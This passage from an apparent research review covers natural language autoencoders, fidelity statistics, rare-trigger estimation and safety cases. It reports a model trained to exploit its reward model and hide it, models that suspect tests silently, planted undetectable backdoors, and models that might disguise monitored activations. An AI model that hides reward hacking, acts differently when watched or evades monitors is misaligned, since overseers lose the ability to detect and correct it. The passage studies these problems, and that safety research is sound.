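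Since the edited description contained the word "mouse", the steering might just have made that word more likely. Another experiment avoids this problem. Its system prompt implied that even numbers would earn a reward, while the user asked for an odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steering with the difference produced more odd numbers than steering with a random vector. However, the original preference for even numbers was fragile, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not reproduce it through the public version of the model.

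They take the result as evidence that the description captures a belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue for a weaker reading, that the edit may work like an extra instruction in the prompt. The experiment would then show that the activation influences the choice, but not whether it holds a belief, a record of the instructions or a tendency towards certain answers.

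A random vector is also a fairly weak control. Hu and Greenblatt used a better one in *Can activation verbalizers surface an internal chain of thought?* (2026), which tests public NLAs on maths problems that the model must answer immediately. One problem asked for the smallest positive whole number n for which 2ⁿ + 1 and 2ⁿ − 1 are both composite. Gemma 3 27B answered 561, a well-known pseudoprime, and the NLA's description mentioned pseudoprimes. Editing the description to fit the actual problem and steering with the difference changed the answer to the correct one, 6.

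Over 65 problems that seemed suitable for this method, steering with the problem's own edit corrected 11 answers, and steering with an edit from a different problem corrected 10. Almost any edit of this kind seems to have worked about as well, so a corrected answer is not good evidence that the description had identified the mistake. Hu and Greenblatt conclude that public NLAs can "possibly, but definitely not reliably" reveal a model's unspoken reasoning.

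### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used NLAs in its audit of Opus 4.6 before release. An early version of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case it replied in Russian, and the NLA descriptions referred to Russian long before the reply, even before the prompt mentioned vodka. This made the researchers suspect faulty training data, and they found examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the response was still in the original language.

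Suspicion of being tested is harder to confirm. In one test, Opus 4.6 learned that an engineer planned to replace it and was having an affair. It declined to blackmail the engineer and did not mention a test, but one description read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

To measure how common test awareness was, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took descriptions at 50 random tokens of each transcript and counted the transcript if a grading model found awareness of a test in any of them. The rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model's output never expressed any suspicion. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports rates of 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, 16% on a test of destructive actions while coding, and under 1% in real conversations.

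The comparison with real conversations is essential because the rule is so sensitive. If the grader wrongly flagged 0.5% of descriptions, independently of one another, the rule would flag 1 − 0.995⁵⁰, or about 22%, of transcripts. The low rate in real conversations means such errors are unlikely to explain the results, unless the grader makes them more often on evaluations.

Nobody can observe directly what the model believes, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues relied on three indirect checks:

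- *Evaluations and real use.* The measured awareness was generally higher on evaluations.
- *Steering.* Adding a direction associated with being tested raised it on all six evaluations tried, and subtracting the direction lowered it.
- *Realism.* Rewriting prompts from 11 evaluations to look more natural lowered it or left it unchanged, though several of the differences were within the noise.

Šekrst and Geld object that a state representing artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would pass all three checks without the model believing that it is being tested. Some of the examples support this objection. The grader counted "Consistent with swebench task format" as awareness, but a model can recognise a format without suspecting a test. Positive steering is also weak evidence, because it adds test-related content to the activations that the verbalizer reads. Negative steering is stronger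 evidence. On three evaluations where the model's output sometimes expressed suspicion of a test, subtracting the direction reduced such content in both the output and the descriptions.

The measure can also miss suspicion. In the blackmail test, it detected less suspicion than the model openly expressed, partly because 50 tokens are a small sample of a long response. But even the descriptions at tokens right next to the expressed suspicion didn't mention it.

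An auditing game tested NLAs on a case with a known answer. Anthropic had trained a version of Haiku 3.5 to exploit flaws in the model that scores its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. AI auditors with an NLA found this motive in 12–15% of runs without seeing the training data, compared with under 3% for auditors with other tools. Explanations from NLAs trained at a later layer mentioned some of the odd behaviours but not the motive behind them, so finding no hidden motive at a single layer is only weak evidence that the model has none.

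Anthropic has since made NLAs a regular part of its audits. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) describes their use during the training of Claude Opus 4.8, when NLA descriptions suggested that the model was reasoning about a grader mentioned in neither its prompt nor its output.

### Good scores from false descriptions

Šekrst and Geld's main objection is that reconstruction only requires a description to identify the activation. Suppose a description reads: "This state is active on words like 'sorry', and it is the model deciding to soften bad news." The words before the comma may be enough to identify the activation. In that case, changing the rest to "and it is the model estimating the reader's social class" would give an equally good reconstruction. The reconstruction score can't distinguish the two claims, but changing the model's activation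 and observing its behaviour could.

In the summer of 2026, researchers trained NLAs from deliberately bad starting texts to test how far this could go. They used the open model Qwen2.5-7B and Anthropic's published code, but with 20,000 documents instead of 100,000.

They first added an irrelevant sentence, saying that Carthage must be destroyed, to all of Claude's starting texts. Reinforcement learning removed the sentence completely within 100 steps, about an eighth of the run. When they worked a love of Carthage into the texts instead, it lasted only slightly longer, with mentions in 9% of descriptions after 100 steps and 0.6% after 200. These additions took up space without helping to identify the activation, so the training discouraged them.

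In the main experiment, Claude wrote starting texts that were related to each snippet but false. One snippet advertised a workshop on Latin American textiles, and Claude's text claimed that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century. The researchers trained one NLA on texts like this and another on Claude's normal guesses, then ran both on 1,000 new snippets. Claude Opus 4.8 split each description into claims and leniently scored each claim from 0 to 1 for whether it was true of the snippet. The researchers called true claims "plausible" because a claim can be true of the text without describing what the model computes.

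| | Normal start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE of the reconstructor on Claude's texts, after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE of the whole NLA, after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims before reinforcement learning | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The two NLAs ended up with nearly the same reconstruction score, although one made plausible claims roughly eleven times as often as the other. Training on reconstruction made the false descriptions slightly more plausible, but it made the normal ones much less plausible.

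The study used one small model and little data, and its best NLA was far less accurate than the one for Opus 4.6. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a roughly flat rate of false claims, so the fall from 21% to 7.6% may not happen in larger NLAs. Even if it doesn't, an FVE of about 0.7 is possible with hardly any true claims, so such a score isn't enough to establish that a description is accurate.

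One likely reason false descriptions can score so well is that a few true words account for most of the score. Even when Claude was supposed to write only falsehoods, it nearly always quoted the last word of the snippet correctly. An NLA trained only on Claude's comments about the last token still reached an FVE of 0.67.

The other is a private code between the two halves. Suppose the verbalizer describes every text about cats as being about dogs, and vice versa. The reconstructor can learn to turn "dog" into a cat activation and "cat" into a dog activation, so reconstruction could be perfect even though every description is false. Because the halves train together, nothing prevents them from learning such a code, and a false warm start could give them most of one.

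In reply to a reader's question, one of the researchers later tried training an NLA to quote the last 64 tokens of the text, but it learned to write loose imitations instead. For a text about a television network's trouble with a web developer, it invented a passage about finding a more reliable one. The NLA's FVE was also 0.67. This was a quick experiment, but it adds to the evidence that very different kinds of text can get about the same score.

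### Looking for private codes

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had looked for hidden codes by rewriting the descriptions. Paraphrasing them, shuffling their points or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, which is good evidence against a code that depends on exact wording or order. But "this text is about dogs" keeps its meaning in French, so the check could easily miss a code like the one above.

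*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) tested whether the reconstructor relied on false words in a description by changing individual words and measuring how much the score fell. Dingeto trained small transformers on stories made by filling slots in a template, so the true content was always known, and then trained NLAs on their activations. In one story, Mia goes to a forest with a compass. The description put her at a market with a mirror, yet it scored 0.94 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Changing either "market" or "mirror" lowered the score by about 0.1, while changing "Mia", which was true, lowered it by only 0.01, so the reconstructor was relying on the false words.

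Codes like this developed in all five ordinary training runs. Dingeto then replaced the reconstructor with one that had never seen the verbalizer's descriptions. In the slots with codes, the share of claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims kept their effect. If the new reconstructor had simply been worse, true claims should have lost some of their effect too.

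A public NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, seems to score well mostly by conveying the gist. It scored 0.84 on the same scale and 0.75 after paraphrasing, but only 0.04 when Dingeto masked the content words. Changing a specific claim to something false made a noticeable difference for only about 2% of 1,517 claims, which Dingeto calls a lower bound because the check isn't very sensitive. Simple classifiers also recovered few specific facts from the activations, so many of the details in the descriptions were probably never in the activations.

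Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, tried using a reconstructor to score labels for sparse autoencoder latents. The activation rebuilt from a label almost never resembled the latent's direction. A poor match is not surprising, because a latent is only one component of an activation, but it might also mean that the reconstructor works only on text in its own verbalizer's style.

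Dingeto's remedy is to train the model under study so that chosen facts stay easy to read from its activations. In the template stories, this eliminated the codes, and new NLAs stated the facts correctly. On Pythia-160M, a small language model, 44–46% of the words a new NLA named were correct, up from about 6%. A separate classifier that read the activations could also catch false claims about the chosen words, even when Dingeto picked the false words to keep the reconstruction score high. But the method protects only facts that someone chose in advance, and most of the benefit disappeared within a few hundred steps when training continued without the method.

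### Rewarding truth and finding hidden words

Another remedy is to reward true claims directly. Bazzani and Mossing trained NLAs on Qwen3-8B, then added a short final stage in which Claude Opus 4.8 scored each description against the text and some sampled continuations. This substantially improved the accuracy of the claims Claude could check. Using the reward throughout training worked less well, because the descriptions became vague and heavily hedged. The scoring instructions gave no credit or penalty for claims about the model's inner state, so the method does not directly train those claims to be true.

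They also found that better reconstruction doesn't always make an NLA more useful. Scores on all their evaluations improved during the first 100 steps of reinforcement learning. After that, some scores kept improving, but the descriptions became worse at revealing how the model solved maths problems and when a book was written, even though reconstruction continued to improve.

Other results suggest that NLAs do more than restate the text. Qwen3-8B usually guessed a writer's native language more accurately from an NLA's descriptions than from the essay itself. Stronger evidence comes from models trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied existing verbalizers to 12 such models without retraining them, and the secret word appeared in the descriptions at 14–27% of positions. In *Verbalizing Activation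 Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) had a verbalizer describe the difference between the activations of such a model and those of the original model. These descriptions revealed the word for most of the models they tried. The verbalizer could not have copied the word from the text, though it might sometimes have guessed it from the hints.

Questions about why a model did something have been harder to answer. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B a series of multiple-choice questions with a mark beside one option. The mark was beside the right answer in the first 30 questions and beside a wrong one in the last. When the model got the last question wrong, they tested whether the description revealed if the mark was responsible. They could check this by removing the mark and asking the question again. Neither more training nor any of their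 changes to the method helped much. They suggest that a single activation may contain little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt.

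## How much a passed test certifies

Each test produces a score from a limited number of runs, but researchers usually want to draw conclusions about runs nobody has made. How well the score supports those conclusions depends on the number of runs and how the researcher chose them.

### A score is an average over chosen tests

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, treats the score as an estimate of a population average. The researcher declares a distribution D of inputs and a distribution Π of interventions, which specifies how often each possible swap or ablation occurs. Each run draws an input X and an intervention I, and gets a score Y between 0 and 1. The quantity to estimate is

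θ = E[Y(X, I)], with X drawn from D and I drawn from Π.

For interchange interventions, Y can be 1 if the network and the explanation agree after the swap and 0 if they don't, so θ is the interchange intervention accuracy. A statement such as "this explanation is 95% faithful" is incomplete unless it specifies D and Π, because changing either can change θ.

If the researcher fixes the number of runs n in advance, Hoeffding's inequality gives a confidence interval. With probability at least 1 − δ, the measured average is within

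√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

of θ. This requires only that the runs are independent and the scores stay between 0 and 1, so it holds however the network works.

Suppose the researcher wants a half-width of 0.01 at 95% confidence, so δ = 0.05. Then n must be at least ln(40)/(2 × 0.01²), or about 18,400 runs. If those runs average 0.96, the researcher can report that θ is between 0.95 and 0.97. A half-width of 0.05 requires only about 740 runs, because the number of runs needed is inversely proportional to the square of the half-width.

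These numbers apply to one explanation chosen in advance. If a researcher tests 100 explanations and reports the best, its score may be partly due to luck. A simple correction is to divide δ by 100, which raises the number of runs needed for a half-width of 0.01 to about 41,500 per explanation.

### Looking early and aiming at failures

Researchers often check the score while a test is running and stop when it looks good enough. This invalidates the ordinary confidence interval, because each look is another chance for the interval to miss θ. With ten looks at 95% confidence, the chance that at least one interval misses can be as high as 50%.

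Asiaee's solution is a confidence sequence, which provides an interval for every n and has at least a 95% chance that *all* of them contain θ. The researcher can then look as often as they like and stop at any time. The simplest version divides the permitted error among all possible looks, giving the nth look

δₙ = 6δ / (π²n²).

These amounts add up to δ, and the intervals are wider as a result. After 18,400 runs the half-width is about 0.025 instead of 0.01, and reaching 0.01 takes about 139,000 runs.

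A more efficient version uses imaginary bets. For each candidate value m of the average, a gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets that the true average isn't m. If it is m, the bets are fair, and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units. The researcher can therefore rule out every m against which the gambler reaches 20. When the scores vary little, the gambler reaches 20 quickly against wrong values of m, so this method needs fewer runs. In Asiaee's experiments, it needed 10 to 30 times fewer.

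Researchers may also want to concentrate on swaps that seem likely to fail. Doing so would normally bias the average, but weighting each result corrects for it. Asiaee draws interventions from the mixture

q = (1 − α)Π + αq̃,

where q̃ favours suspected failures, and multiplies each score by Π(I)/q(I). Suppose a swap has probability 0.01 under Π and 0.5 under q̃, and α is 0.3. It then has probability 0.157 under the mixture, so each result from it counts for only 0.01/0.157, or about 0.06. No weight can exceed 1/(1 − α), which is about 1.43 here.

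This keeps the estimate valid, but it didn't save any runs in Asiaee's comparison. To show that a poor explanation scored below 0.70, plain sampling took a median of 88 runs, while a failure-seeking sampler, which learned from earlier failures, took 118. To show that a good explanation scored at least 0.90, the medians were 1,217 and 3,800. The first difference may be noise, because there were only five repeats of each task and the failure-seeking sampler needed fewer runs in three of the first task's five.

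### Results with intervals attached

Asiaee tested simplified versions of a small network that classifies handwritten digits. One of the network's layers has 512 units, and each simplified version kept between 64 and 256 of them. The test swapped each retained unit's activation, with a fixed probability, for its value on another image, then compared the simplified network's answers with the original's. The table shows the agreement for versions that kept 256 units.

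| How the simplified network was made | Half of units swapped | One tenth swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the units that vary most | 0.689 | 0.990 |
| Merge units using learned maps | 0.559 | 0.984 |
| Keep units at random | 0.521 | 0.954 |

None of the 12 simplified networks reached 0.90 with half the units swapped, but several did with one tenth swapped, and 64 runs were enough to certify this for the best one. The two columns use the same networks and differ only in Π.

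In the last row, a network that kept a random half of its units still agreed with the original 95% of the time under the milder swaps, probably because those swaps leave most of the layer's information in place. A certified score of 0.95 is therefore weak evidence for an explanation unless the researcher also reports how a random explanation scores on the same test.

The score also depends on how agreement is measured. For one explanation under the more severe swaps, counting matching answers gave 0.674 and a measure based on KL divergence gave 0.578, with confidence intervals that didn't overlap. Under milder swaps, the two measures were statistically indistinguishable.

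Asiaee also tested the circuit that GPT-2 small uses to choose a name. The test patches some attention heads' activations from a clean prompt into a run on a corrupted one and measures how much of the original preference for the right name returns:

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted), limited to the range from 0 to 1.

Restoring three heads recovered 0.964 on average, seven recovered 0.959, and 13 recovered 0.972. The half-widths were about 0.005 after 2,000 runs, so the estimates are precise, but they hardly distinguish a three-head circuit from a 13-head one.

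This happens because the three heads copy the name to the output, so restoring them restores the answer whatever the earlier heads did to produce it. The result shows that those three heads carry the answer, but it provides almost no evidence about whether the account of the other ten is correct. Asiaee makes a similar, more general point that the method addresses how to estimate a quantity from limited data, not whether the explanation captures the right causal structure.

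### Failures too rare to sample

An average can be precise and still leave room for rare failures. Suppose a researcher makes 3,000 runs and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of this is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. The largest p for which it is at least 5% satisfies

p ≈ −ln(0.05) / 3,000 ≈ 3 / 3,000 = 0.1%.

So the researcher can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. This bound is much tighter than Hoeffding's interval, which has a half-width of about 2.5% for the same number of runs, but a failure rate of 0.1% would still mean about a thousand failures in a million uses.

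Suppose the network misbehaves only when the input contains a trigger that occurs once in a million inputs. The probability that 3,000 runs all miss it is (1 − 10⁻⁶)³⁰⁰⁰, or 99.7%. It would take about 3 million runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the trigger at least once. In a billion uses, it would occur about a thousand times. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) explains more generally that when a rate is far below 1/n, a sample of n runs almost always contains no cases, so it can't distinguish a rate of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰.

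Swapping activations doesn't help, because it tests only information that varies across the inputs. A component that detects the trigger would represent "absent" in all 3,000 runs, so an explanation that omits the component will score as well as one that includes it.

A researcher who suspects a particular trigger can build inputs that contain it. Then 3,000 runs without a failure bound the failure rate *given the trigger* at about 0.1%, which is a much more useful result. But this only works for triggers that someone has thought of. And even if a trigger is rare in the declared distribution, an attacker can use it every time.

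### Close distributions can differ completely on rare events

A more demanding test would compare the full distribution of the network's outputs with the distribution that the explanation predicts. A standard measure of the difference between two distributions P and Q is the total variation distance,

TV(P, Q) = max |P(A) − Q(A)|, taken over all events A.

If the distance is at most ε, no event's probability differs between P and Q by more than ε. This is informative about common events. With ε = 0.01, an event that has a 40% probability under P has a probability of 39–41% under Q. But an event with a probability below ε under P could have zero probability under Q.

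Suppose P and Q describe two assistants that behave identically except on one request in a million, when the P assistant displays a harmless error message and the Q assistant deletes the user's files. The total variation distance between P and Q is only 10⁻⁶, even though the two assistants behave completely differently when something unusual happens.

Sampling more outputs helps only slowly. For any test based on n independent outputs, the probability of raising an alarm differs between P and Q by at most nε. With 3,000 outputs and ε = 10⁻⁶, the difference is at most 0.3 percentage points, so no analysis of the outputs can reliably tell the assistants apart.

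A high fidelity score can support a claim about ordinary performance but not one about catastrophes. If a network and its explanation give different outputs on at most 1% of inputs, the distance between their output distributions is at most 0.01. That may be close enough to predict the network's accuracy. But any behaviour that occurs on less than 1% of inputs could fall entirely on the inputs that the explanation gets wrong. If the worst outcome has a loss of c, the expected losses can differ by as much as 0.01c, which is still large when c is enormous.

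### Behaviour planted to escape tests

Better searches can find some rare triggers, but no efficient method can find all of them if certain standard cryptographic assumptions are true. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that someone who trains a model for a client can plant hidden behaviour that the client has no efficient way to detect. In one version, the client can only run the model. A stronger version, for certain simple training methods, holds even when the client can inspect the weights and the training data.

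Any practical test of an explanation is an efficient procedure, so under the conditions of the stronger version it would give nearly the same results on a clean model and on one with planted behaviour. Passing the test therefore can't rule out planted behaviour, whatever the explanation.

The theorem is about a malicious trainer, so it doesn't show that ordinary training produces undetectable behaviour by accident. It also doesn't apply equally to every way of planting a backdoor. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker who can influence a model only through the labels on its training data. If the model can learn to recognise the trigger from those labels, a defender with the same number of labelled examples can learn to recognise it too by repeating the training, so the attacker has no cryptographic advantage.

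This reassurance is quite limited because the defender needs examples of inputs that set off the behaviour. Kaneko's result concerns reconstructing a trigger from such examples, not discovering that a model has one. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest working on protections that don't depend on detection, such as verifying that the training was done correctly.

### Outside the tested distribution

Everything so far assumes that the network will receive the same kinds of input as in the test. If it receives different kinds, the confidence interval no longer applies, and more runs on the old inputs won't help.

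Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) measured how much this matters in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. They trained small transformers on sequences of balanced brackets, with 20 bracket types and nesting up to 10 deep. The models had to predict the type of each closing bracket. The researchers then simplified how the second attention layer chooses where to attend and compared the simplified model with the original.

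One method simplified a model by keeping only the few directions in which the attention layer's queries and keys vary most. With four directions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on new sequences with familiar patterns of opening and closing brackets. On unfamiliar patterns, the original remained almost perfect, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. Someone who relied on the simplified model would have underestimated how well the original generalises.

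Another simplification, which forced each position to attend only to its highest-scoring earlier position, made the opposite error. It matched the original closely on both familiar and unfamiliar patterns, but on brackets nested more deeply than in training, it did slightly better than the original, which was right about 75% of the time. Passing one test outside the training distribution therefore didn't guarantee passing another.

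Friedman and colleagues suggest that simplifications keep the features that explain most of the variation in the activations, while generalisation may depend on features that explain less. For example, the simplified models seemed to preserve whether the nesting depth was odd or even but lose finer information about depth. The coarse information was usually enough on familiar sequences.

A similar gap appeared in models trained to predict the next character of Java code. Simplifying individual attention heads changed the predictions more on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The worst case was a head that seemed to copy repeated words, as an induction head does. When the model had to complete a word from earlier in the code, simplifying this head reduced agreement with the original model to 75% on Java and as low as 61% on the other languages. But there was no clear gap on Java code with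 deeper nesting, perhaps because human-written code contains other clues about which bracket to close.

The experiments used small models and simplified one component at a time. Simplifying a whole circuit could produce larger gaps. Researchers should choose the shift before testing. If an explanation is supposed to predict behaviour in new languages, some of the test inputs should be in languages that weren't used to find it.

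### Proofs instead of samples

Instead of sampling, one can prove something about every input. A brute-force proof runs the network on all of them, but this quickly becomes impossible. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ sequences of only ten tokens. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses an explanation of the network to shorten the proof.

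Researchers trained 151 one-layer transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. According to their explanation, each model's single attention head attends much more to larger numbers and copies whichever number it attends to. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4.

A compact proof consists of a program that reads a network's weights and calculates a number b, and a mathematical argument that b never exceeds the network's true accuracy, whatever the weights. Running the program on a particular network then proves that the network's accuracy is at least b. The length of the proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations in that run.

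The explanation saves work by showing which cases don't need separate checks. For example, a network of this kind is correct on a sequence if it is correct on certain simpler sequences made from the same numbers, each with at most three different values. That reduces the main part of the check from 64⁴ combinations (about 16.8 million) to roughly 64³ (about 262,000). More detailed explanations allow further shortcuts.

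| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 2⁴⁷ | 0.9992 |
| Use part of the explanation | 2²⁵ | 0.953 |
| Use all of it | 2²¹ | 0.702 |

The middle proof needs about 4 million times fewer operations than brute force and loses less than five percentage points. The shortest proof needs 16 times fewer operations than the middle one but loses much more.

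Causal scrubbing fills the unexplained parts of a network with random values, whereas a proof has to assume the worst possible values. A proof therefore has no sampling error, and helpful and harmful errors can't cancel in the average. A proof also makes the quality of the explanation measurable. Among proofs of similar length, Gross and colleagues found higher bounds for networks that matched the explanation's simplifications more closely.

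The same worst-case assumption is the method's main obstacle. When the researchers approximated several weight matrices separately, the small errors from each approximation mostly didn't build up in the real network. But they had no explanation for this, so the proof had to assume that the errors combined in the worst possible way. This made the error bound orders of magnitude too large and the accuracy bound trivial. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation for why errors don't build up, which would make this a serious problem for deeper networks.

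Later work extended the approach to networks that combine two elements of a mathematical group, such as two rotations of a shape. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) reports a new explanation that gives tighter bounds with shorter proofs than earlier ones. Comparing bounds and proof lengths is a useful way to choose between rival explanations, and *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out that it works for explanations found by any method. However, these networks are still small, and their tasks are ones a researcher can specify exactly.

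A proof may not rule out rare triggers either. An accuracy bound of 0.953 leaves up to 4.7% of the 16.8 million inputs, or about 790,000, on which the network could do anything. Ruling out a one-in-a-million failure would require a bound above 0.999999, far tighter than any of the shorter proofs achieved. A proof about accuracy on sequences of four numbers also doesn't cover inputs or harms outside that specification.

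### Estimating rare events

A less strict alternative is to estimate the rate of rare failures without proving a bound. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has worked on this problem since Wu and Hilton's study, which used transformers with one, two and four layers. Wu and Hilton fed the models random sequences from eight simple distributions, such as strings of Spanish tokens, and tried to estimate how often a chosen token would be the model's top prediction. They chose tokens for which this happened between once in 100,000 and once in a billion inputs, measured over about 4.3 billion samples. Each estimation method could call the model only 65,536 times.

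Their most accurate methods used importance sampling, which searches for inputs that make the rare output more likely and then corrects for the search. If p is the original distribution and q the new one,

P(rare output) = E[(p(x)/q(x)) × 1(rare output)], with x drawn from q,

where 1(rare output) is 1 if the output occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a trigger has probability 10⁻⁶ under p, but the search raises it to 0.1. Then a thousand samples will contain about 100 triggers. Each counts for 10⁻⁵, so the estimate comes out at about 10⁻⁶.

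Importance sampling fails if the search never finds a trigger. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input with a particular hash is infeasible, but the hash's frequency is easy to estimate because the outputs behave as if they were random.

They therefore also tried a method that doesn't need to find a triggering input. It records activations just before the output, splits each into two uncorrelated parts, and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 real activations into about 4.3 billion synthetic ones, and the method counts how many of these would produce the rare output. It did better than ordinary sampling but worse than importance sampling. Its weakness is that it assumes the two parts are independent. A similar assumption failed when researchers built GPT-2 activations from independently chosen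 latents.

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) found that importance sampling often gives an estimate of exactly zero for the rarest outputs, while the recombination method tends to overestimate their probabilities. They also point out that Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice.

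Their own method reaches the rare event in stages. A probability of 10⁻⁹, for example, could be the product of nine stages that each have probability 0.1. At each stage, the method keeps the activations closest to producing the rare output, copies them and varies the copies slightly. This was more accurate than the recombination method on the one- and four-layer models when underestimates and overestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted much more, the recombination method could do better because it tended to overestimate. For a safety audit, a method that overestimates may be preferable to a more accurate one that sometimes misses a danger. The staged method draws samples from a fitted model of the activations, so its estimates can be wrong if real activations don't follow that model.

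ARC's larger aim is to replace samples with explanations. ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes a hypothetical catastrophe that requires three independent conditions, each with a one-in-a-million probability. Observing it by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate each rate separately with about 3 million runs in total, then multiply the rates to get 10⁻¹⁸.

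ARC conjectures that something similar is possible for any network. Its "matching sampling principle" is that every network has an explanation, at most about as large as the network, that allows an estimate at least as accurate as sampling in the same time. An early version had a loophole because the explanation could simply contain the answer, so the current version requires one explanation to work for many randomly chosen questions about the network.

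ARC expects these explanations to be as large as the network and possibly just as incomprehensible to people, so an algorithm would read them. In a later overview of its plans, ARC describes training a model until its estimated rate of catastrophic behaviour is acceptably low. That would require an estimator that stays accurate while training pushes the estimate down.

So far, the method works mainly on untrained networks. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, studied networks with random weights and normally distributed inputs. Their algorithm starts with the mean and covariance of the inputs, and other numbers that describe departures from a normal distribution. It then calculates how each layer changes them, without running any inputs through the network.

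For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, 5,695 samples took a similar amount of computation to the algorithm. With that many samples, sampling becomes worse than always guessing zero once the probability falls below about 1 in 5,695. The algorithm's typical error was under 30% even for probabilities of about 1 in 570,000. It did less well on deeper networks, and with eight hidden layers its most detailed version was less accurate than sampling with the same amount of computation.

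*ARC's research agenda*, a critique, calls this the programme's one concrete result. The step to trained networks is large, because training creates structure, such as a trigger, that the calculation doesn't account for. Wu and colleagues propose separating what a network has learned from what is still random in its weights, and expect this to require a record of how training changed the network.

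## What the tests add to a safety argument

A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know how it will behave. A passed test supports a conclusion about the model's behavior only when combined with other premises, and which premises are needed depends on the claim.

Suppose a model refuses to write malware, and researchers think that one direction in a middle layer represents "harmful request" and that later layers use it to decide whether to refuse. The explanation passes its tests. Swapping the direction's value between two harmful requests changes nothing, and inserting its value from a harmless request makes the model comply. The developer might want to draw any of three conclusions from this.

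| Claim | What the test can supply | What else has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| This direction produces the refusals in the test data | Evidence that the refusals don't depend on what the explanation leaves out | No other feature coincides with "harmful request" in those data |
| The model will refuse harmful requests in new settings | A mechanism on which to base predictions | The direction still detects harm there, and nothing overrides it |
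| The model has no hidden aim or rare dangerous response | A check on any particular aim or trigger that someone suspects | The search for suspects would have found every one that matters |

The tests are best suited to the claim about the test data. In new settings, the model could fail even if the explanation is correct. For example, if the direction doesn't respond to malware requests in a rare language, the model will write the malware, as the explanation predicts. An explanation can add to ordinary testing here, because researchers can measure the direction on many new kinds of request and look for weak responses before anyone finds a harmful request that the model obeys.

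The claim about hidden aims needs much more evidence. A model might write malware whenever it reads a certain passphrase, and an explanation of its ordinary refusals would not cover that behavior. Random sampling would almost certainly miss the passphrase, as it would other rare triggers, and researchers can build test inputs only for a passphrase they already suspect.

### Interpretability in published safety cases

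*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes a safety case as a structured rationale for believing that AI systems are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The argument can be that a model is unable to cause one, that control measures would prevent one, or that the model is trustworthy even though it could do harm. A fourth category, for much more powerful systems, relies on credible AI advisers. Interpretability mostly bears on trustworthiness, although a monitor that reads activations could also be a control measure.

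Roger Grosse of Anthropic outlined a case based on interpretability in *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* (2024). ASL-4 was Anthropic's label for models that might cause catastrophic harm through misuse or by acting autonomously. The sketch has four main parts:

1. Use sparse autoencoders or something similar to find features of high concern, such as an intention to carry out a harmful plan.
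2. Monitor those features in testing and deployment, and withdraw the model if they activate more than a handful of times.
3. Steer the model's features to check whether its behaviour depends on believing that it is in a test.
4. Have one team train deliberately misaligned models, and check whether another team's tools can detect them.

The steering step is similar to the tests in earlier sections. If the model behaves well for reasons unrelated to being watched, changing its apparent belief about being watched should not change its behavior. This also assumes that the steered feature represents that belief and not, for example, the formatting of a benchmark.

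Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill objected to the first step because automatic labelling requires examples of a feature activating, and a feature of high concern, by design, almost never activates on harmless outputs. Researchers could get examples by writing stories about villains or training a misaligned model, but they would then need to argue that the real model would use the same features if it had a harmful plan of its own. The sketch acknowledges similar problems, including that features may not separate harmful contexts from harmless ones, and concludes that none of its three cases fully deals with the risk of sabotage.

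If developers train a model by penalising it whenever a monitored feature activates, the model may learn to pursue the same plan without activating that feature. The sketch therefore rules out training on the features that a safety case relies on. It also assumes that, without such training, a model couldn't work out how to disguise its activations, and states that a real safety case would have to justify this assumption.

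UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, distinguishes between using interpretability to detect misalignment and using it to remove it. To rely on a detector, a developer needs separate evidence that it is accurate, perhaps from a red team. To rely on removal, the developer also has to show that the unwanted aim is gone, because an edit might disable the feature that revealed the aim and leave the aim in place.

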